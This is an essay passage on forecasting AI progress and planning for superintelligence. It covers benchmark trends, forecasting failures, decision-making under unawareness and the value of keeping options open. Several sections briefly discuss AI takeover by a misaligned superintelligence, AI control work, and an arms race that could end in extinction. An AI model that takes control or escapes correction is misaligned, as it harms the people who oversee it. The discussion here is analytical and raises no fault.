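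Someone who holds the strong claim could also reply that both of Hanson's changes happened among people with the same kind of brain. A forager could have learned to farm, and farmers' children went to work in factories. Hanson's data include no change to an economy run by minds whose thoughts people can't follow. If such a change happens, his method might still predict the economy's growth rate correctly, but it wouldn't predict what the economy would produce or whether people would get any of it.

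### A steady index of AI progress

Recent progress in AI can be used to test whether broad trends are easier to forecast than particular events. The evidence all predates any singularity, so it can't show that either kind of forecast would work after one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The best model scored 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch finds since September 2024. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166. Such small differences are normal because Epoch recalculates all the scores whenever it adds results.

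A straight line through the best scores from September 2024 to August 2025 would have predicted the September 2026 score almost exactly. But the prediction depends heavily on which scores the line goes through.

| Straight line through | Prediction for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 137 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | 161 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | 166 |
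| Actual score | 166 or 167 |

The first line is about 30 points too low. GPT-4's score is uncertain, but even if it were at the bottom of Epoch's 90 percent range, the line would reach only 146. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the index began to rise much faster. Popper described this kind of failure, and it happened here without a superintelligence. The third line is accurate because it starts just after the change, so a forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn it.

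Forecasting which model would lead was harder than forecasting the best score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and that a model typically held it for about seven weeks.

### Benchmarks that jumped

Scores on single benchmarks changed much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of small interactive puzzles without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave a best score of 0.5 percent at its launch in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Six months later, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent fourteen months later,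 according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) by QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet. The two mathematics scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between, after finding errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

These jumps are compatible with a steady index. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

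$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's index value, $D$ is the value at which models score 50 percent, and $k$ measures how steep the curve is. Scores barely move while $C$ is far below $D$, rise quickly as it passes $D$, and level off near 100 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives three more results for Tier 4. A curve with $D = 156$ and $k = 0.35$ comes close to all four.

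| Model | Index | Score on Tier 4 | Score on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150 | below 10% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | 159 | about 75% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162 | 88% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 97.6% | 98% |

The fit uses hindsight, and it is partly circular because Epoch calculates the index from benchmark scores. Before the jump, a forecaster would have had to guess the curve's steepness, $k$. Suppose the best score is 5 percent and the index is rising by 14 points a year. Models will reach 50 percent in about seven months if $k$ is 0.35, but in about seventeen months if $k$ is 0.15. For ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a forecaster had only scores below 1 percent, and nobody could have worked out from those when the steep part would begin.

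A test score can depend as much on the details of the test as on the model. Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9 percent with different software around it, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. Anyone forecasting the ARC-AGI-3 score for that day would have needed to specify the software.

### A trend that outgrew its measure

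METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. It also fitted exponential curves to the horizons of successive models, and the doubling time depended on the fit's start date. The table extends each curve for a year from November 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5.

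| Curve fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon predicted for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 92 hours |

METR's tasks can't be used to determine which of these predictions was best. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A trend can thus continue after forecasters lose the means to check it. Epoch tries to avoid this problem by adding harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

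### Forecasts that were too low

Experts have also been badly wrong about particular events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely an AI system was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts put the chance at 8.6 percent. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

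One such miss proves little, since unlikely things happen. But in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. If forecasters judged the overall pace well and were merely unlucky with particular events, some events should have come later than they expected. Errors mostly in one direction suggest that they misjudged the pace too.

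An accurate forecast of the index can still leave out what people most want to know. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two that then led the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Averaging also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. Lee gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 has 167.

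Even someone who had predicted the index to the nearest point would not have known to expect the most striking events of late 2026. In November, in *AI #196*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. By his account, the proof was at first 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. In December, in *AI #197*, he reported that the American government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid change to new forms of encryption after recent advances in cryptography. The proof matters mainly to mathematicians, but broken encryption could affect anyone with a bank account.

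According to the same issue of Mowshowitz's blog, OpenAI has proposed another broad measure, the perplexity of its models before any specialised training. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity is averaged over an enormous amount of text, which is a reason to expect it to change smoothly. It is even further removed from particular events than Epoch's index.

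All these trends formed while people did nearly all the research that made AI better, and that may already be changing. The Macedonian news site Denar.mk, in *Anthropic шокираше*, reports that METR found Anthropic's internal models to be roughly doubling the pace of the company's AI progress, though with many uncertainties. If the index continues on its present line while machines take over more of the research, forecasters will have some reason to think the trend doesn't depend on who does it. If the index bends sharply upward, the years since 2024 will be as poor a guide to later progress as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were to 2026.

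## Planning when some outcomes cannot be imagined

People have to decide how to prepare for superintelligence even if they can't tell whether a trend will continue after it arrives. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom considered the strong claim that nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity. He argued that if this were true, nobody could know how present actions would affect that world, so people would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in one way instead of another.

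This objection shows how hard it is to believe the strong claim consistently. In his reply to the critics, Vinge wrote that a slow transition to superintelligence would be much safer than a fast one and that he hoped for it. Calling a slow transition safer is a forecast about its results. The objection doesn't refute the strong claim, however. If no doctor understands an illness, a patient has no medical reason to prefer one treatment to another, but this lack of a reason isn't evidence that somebody understands the illness.

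Having "no reason to prefer" one policy to another can mean that the two are equally good or that nobody can compare them. If they are equally good, adding a dollar to one makes it better. But someone torn between careers in medicine and music usually won't choose medicine just because a hospital offers slightly more pay, which suggests that they can't compare the two careers. The strong claim would leave policies incomparable, since people would need to know something about the results to call them equal.

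Sandberg and Hanson complained that the claim discouraged discussion. Sandberg said that many conversations ended when someone announced that nobody could predict anything about the later world, much as religious discussions end when someone invokes the will of God. He thought this also made people feel helpless. Hanson wrote that Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried to analyze the subject, and he asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge replied that speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the change was slow. He presumably meant that people could still influence a slow change. But they have at least as much reason to think ahead about a fast one, because they would have no time to correct their mistakes.

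A belief can discourage inquiry and still be true. But people who stop looking for predictions won't find any, so their lack of predictions doesn't support the strong claim.

### An incomplete list of possibilities

Someone about to roll a die is uncertain about the result but can list all six possibilities. Unawareness means not having thought of some possibilities, and so being unable to assign them probabilities.

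The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give a simplified example from Australia in the 1920s. A conservationist can release a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, or keep paying people to dig it up. The conservationist considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but never thinks that it might eat native plants instead. In reality, the moth destroyed the cactus, but the cane toads that Queensland's sugar industry released in 1935 to eat beetles became pests.

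Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in a decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Early industrialists were unaware of global warming because they lacked the science, while someone choosing a job may be unaware of its health risks through absent-mindedness. Unawareness is therefore much broader than cognitive closure, and people can often overcome it by talking to somebody else. That would be harder if a superintelligence had strong cognitive uncontainability, so that its methods depended on causes people can't yet model.

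People who are unaware of an important consequence sometimes choose well by luck. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, importing coal looked like a workable alternative. The country's leaders didn't consider the climate, which now seems one of the best reasons for their choice. A consequence nobody considered can just as easily make a decision turn out badly.

People can predict that they will become aware of a new possibility without knowing what it will be, just as they can with future discoveries. For example, supporters of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight admit that science can't yet predict all the consequences, so they should expect some surprises.

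### The catch-all

People can prepare for surprises by adding "something I have not thought of" to their list of possibilities. Philosophers call this the catch-all hypothesis. People can estimate its probability from how often earlier lists turned out to be incomplete.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in a 2006 book that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of before anyone had conceived of a later theory that fit the same evidence about as well. Physicists comparing theories of gravity in 1850, for instance, did not consider curved spacetime. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, but this works only if the right theory is among those they consider. Stanford concluded that present scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too.

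His critics reply that modern scientists search much more thoroughly. A missing theory may also make little difference to a forecast, as Newton's and Einstein's theories do for a thrown ball. The effects of earlier inventions are probably a better guide to superintelligence than the history of physics. Suppose someone studies ten inventions and finds that the most important effect of four of them was one that nobody had considered. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate probabilities from few cases, gives

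$$\frac{4+1}{10+2} \approx 42\%$$

for the next invention. If superintelligence is stranger than any of the ten, the right figure may be higher.

It is much harder to say how good or bad the catch-all would be. Consider a policy with a 50 percent chance of a result worth 10, a 30 percent chance of one worth −10, and a 20 percent chance of something nobody has thought of, worth $v$. Its expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is

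$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-10) + 0.2\,v = 2 + 0.2\,v$$

The policy is worse than nothing if $v$ is below −10. A record of past surprises gives some idea of how often they happen, but it doesn't determine how good or bad the next one will be.

Failing to imagine an outcome matters less when the stakes are limited. If no outcome could be worth less than −10, the policy would be at least as good as doing nothing, whatever the surprise was. A chess player who overlooks a move can lose only the game. But superintelligence might lead to anything from human extinction to lives far better than any today, and nobody knows where the limits are.

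### Making room for a new possibility

When someone thinks of a new possibility, they have to take probability from the old ones. The usual rule for learning, conditionalisation, doesn't cover this because it applies when people learn that something they had already considered is true. They then remove the possibilities this rules out and scale up the rest in proportion.

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule that works in the opposite direction. People who become aware of a new possibility should scale down the old ones in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If the new possibility takes a probability of $q$, an old possibility $A$ goes from $P(A)$ to

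$$P^{+}(A) = (1-q)\,P(A)$$

Suppose a forecaster expects either one superintelligence to take charge or several to share power, then thinks of a third possibility and gives it a probability of 0.25.

| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One superintelligence takes charge | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Several share power | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Superintelligent machines leave the Earth to humans | not considered | 0.25 |

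The first possibility is one and a half times as likely as the second both before and after the change. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) notes that the rule doesn't fully determine the new probabilities, so the forecaster has to get the 0.25 from somewhere else.

Keeping the ratio between the old possibilities' probabilities makes sense if the new possibility has no bearing on which of the old ones is true. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe a filmgoer who thinks a cinema is twice as likely to be showing a German film as a French one, and expects either a thriller or a comedy. When the filmgoer realises that the film could be a drama, there is no obvious reason to change the odds on its language.

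But Steele and Stefánsson deny that rational people must always keep the ratio, because a new idea can change how the old ones relate to one another. For example, suppose that before a test, an evaluator thinks an AI model is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong models pass the test 90 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. The model passes, so the evaluator now thinks it is nine times as likely to be strong as weak.

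The evaluator then realises that the answers may have leaked into the model's training data, which would let weak models pass 90 percent of the time too. If the chance of a leak is one half, weak models pass 50 percent of the time overall, and the model is now only 1.8 times as likely to be strong as weak. The old ratio of nine no longer holds because it depended on weak models rarely passing.

Schipper found that even slight doubt about one's original probabilities can make the rule appear to fail. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) proposes that when new possibilities arise, people should first work out how the list of possibilities has changed, and only then assign probabilities to the new list.

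Forecasts about superintelligence will probably need this kind of revision often, because many of them rely on untested assumptions about what a superintelligence would want. Neither proposal helps someone who has to plan before the new idea arrives.

### Ranking acts by all their consequences

An impartial altruist gives weight to everyone an act affects, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that unawareness leaves impartial altruists with no reason to rank any act above any other. On this view, they can't justify working to prevent an AI catastrophe rather than doing nothing, at least by appeal to the total consequences.

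Outcomes that nobody has thought of are only part of the problem. The consequences people do think of may be a biased sample, since those who want to act will probably think more readily of reasons for acting. These possibilities are also vague. For example, a takeover by a superintelligence with the wrong aims could mean that it turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humans 1 percent of the space it controls. One reasonable person might consider the first version four times as likely as the second, while another might consider it a quarter as likely.

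DiGiovanni therefore evaluates each act using many sets of probabilities, and counts one act as better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every set. He applies this to AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad aims. He estimates that working on it could lower the chance of a lasting AI takeover by up to 2 percentage points or raise it by up to 1 point, for instance by making companies complacent. He says that he made the numbers up, and that nobody has grounds for a narrower range.

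This conclusion is close to Bostrom's but requires much weaker assumptions. People may know a great deal about the world after the singularity and still be unable to tell which act is better overall. If DiGiovanni is right, even the moderate claim could leave impartial altruists without guidance. They would still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion, which DiGiovanni (2026) mentions in *Cluelessness*.

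DiGiovanni rejects the reply that the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out on average. He argues that not knowing which effects are larger is no reason to think they are exactly equal, and that discovering a new effect would upset the balance anyway. He seems right, and this is again the difference between equal and incomparable policies. But people who have to choose may still treat unknown effects as balanced for lack of a better rule.

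Others say that the argument would rule out ordinary decisions, because nobody can list every possible consequence of eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni replies that people understand everyday choices much better, so arbitrary assumptions don't change the verdict on them. That reply works for the sandwich, but its implications are less clear for decisions in between, such as which safety rules an AI company should adopt next year.

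*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) points out that people can adopt a better-informed judge's verdict without seeing the evidence, as patients do when they take a doctor's advice. If such a judge existed, impartial altruists could rank actions without themselves listing the consequences. But no human has seen a world run by superintelligence, so the first well-informed judge might be a superintelligence, and people would have to know its aims before they could trust its advice.

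The easiest part of the argument to doubt is the requirement that one act have the higher expected value under every set of probabilities. If an act had an expected value of −1 under one set and a million under all the others, the requirement would rule out preferring it to doing nothing. A more lenient rule compares the midpoints of the two acts' ranges of expected value, but this can give strange results. In the table, the values come from three sets of probabilities, and the last two rows add an event that neither act affects.

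| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Act B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act A plus the event | 4 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Act B plus the event | 1 | 11 | −9 | 1 |

Act A is better without the event and act B is better with it, even though the event adds the same amount to both acts under each set. So DiGiovanni's requirement is easier to criticize than to replace.

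His argument is most convincing for people who care about all consequences, however distant. A government that wants its citizens to be alive in ten years has a narrower goal, so fewer unimagined effects could change which policy best achieves that goal.

### Forecasts with conditions attached

For a narrow goal, people can sometimes compare policies without knowing what the catch-all contains. Suppose planners give the catch-all a probability of $q$, and think that a result $R$ has probability $p$ if one of the possibilities on their list comes true. Then

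$$(1-q)\,p \;\le\; P(R) \;\le\; (1-q)\,p + q$$

We get the lower limit by assuming that $R$ never happens if the catch-all is true, and the upper limit by assuming that it always does. Suppose $R$ is human survival and a safety measure would raise $p$ from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing $q$.

| Probability of the catch-all | Chance of survival without the measure | Chance of survival with the measure |
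|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.225 to 0.475 | 0.675 to 0.925 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.45 to 0.95 |

With a catch-all of 0.25, the measure is better for survival whatever the planners have failed to imagine. With 0.5, the ranges overlap and the measure might be worse. The ranges don't overlap as long as $q$ is below 0.375. Planners can do this calculation for survival because it is a single result they can describe in advance, but they couldn't do it for the total value of everything that happens.

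Here, $p$ is a conditional forecast, because it applies only if the truth is somewhere on the list. Hanson's forecast that wages will fall close to the cost of running a copied mind is also conditional, since it depends on cheap copying and many competitors. People can use a conditional forecast without knowing whether the condition will hold. If they dislike the predicted result, they can try to prevent the condition, for instance by limiting copying.

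### Scenarios and early signs

Vinge preferred to plan with scenarios, which are detailed stories about how things might go. In his 1998 reply, he admitted that his scenarios contradicted one another and said this was natural. He used them to work out which strategies were safest and what symptoms to watch for.

Vinge described a scenario in which no singularity has happened by 2050 and someone has to write an essay explaining why this was obvious all along. In the essay, progress stalls because of software, and large computer systems keep failing. Vinge made up a law for this scenario, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the most that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware then adds the same fixed amount, so hardware a million times as powerful brings only six such gains. Vinge didn't claim that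 the law was true, and he had no way to measure what software achieves.

He then looked for signs that would distinguish this future from one with a singularity. Repeated failures of large systems would be weak evidence, because he expected some in either case. He thought the way people built software would be more informative. He would bet on the stalled future if they went on designing it step by step, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to methods more like biology, whose results they couldn't fully determine. He guessed that within ten or fifteen years, the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in biological terms.

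A sign is useful for telling two scenarios apart if it is much more likely in one than in the other. Suppose the two scenarios start out equally likely. If big failures have a 90 percent chance of occurring in the stalled future and a 70 percent chance in the other, seeing them raises the probability of the stalled future only to 56 percent. If biological methods have an 80 percent chance of appearing on the way to a singularity and a 20 percent chance otherwise, seeing them raises the probability of a singularity to 80 percent.

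Vinge chose a good sign. In 2012, fourteen years after he wrote this, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The most capable AI systems today are also neural networks, which developers train on data instead of writing their rules by hand. By Vinge's test, this is evidence that a singularity is coming, but not about what the world will be like afterwards.

Vinge also used scenarios to identify dangers. In one, two countries race to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever is first will win permanently. They spy on each other and take increasing risks in the final hours. Vinge thought the race might lead to human extinction. People can see why such a race would be dangerous, and try to prevent it, without understanding any of the superintelligence's thoughts.

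Scenarios are of limited use under unawareness because nobody can watch for the signs of a future they haven't imagined. A detailed scenario can also seem more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true.

### Keeping options open

The Australian conservationist could have prepared for surprises without knowing what they would be. People can stop digging up cactus at any time, but they can't recall moths after releasing them. Someone who expects to become aware of new possibilities has a reason to prefer the choice they can reverse.

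Suppose an irreversible act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, so its expected value is zero. If waiting a year loses 1 unit of value but will reveal what the act is worth, a planner can wait and then act only if it is worth 10. The expected value of waiting is $0.5 \times 10 - 1 = 4$. The same reasoning applies if the planner expects to learn something important but can't say what.

Waiting isn't always safe, however. Rivals may act in the meantime, and people may die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. Saving money for later or doing more research can also have consequences that nobody has imagined, so an impartial altruist who accepts DiGiovanni's argument can't assume either is better than the alternatives.

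Waiting also helps planners only if they learn something and can still act on it. If Vinge was right that ordinary humans would find the later world inexplicable even while living in it, they might learn little by waiting until superintelligence had arrived. If the superintelligence was also in charge, they might be unable to change course whatever they learned. The most valuable options would then be those that people could use before it arrived, such as delaying building a system they don't understand, or afterwards while they could still correct it or switch it off.
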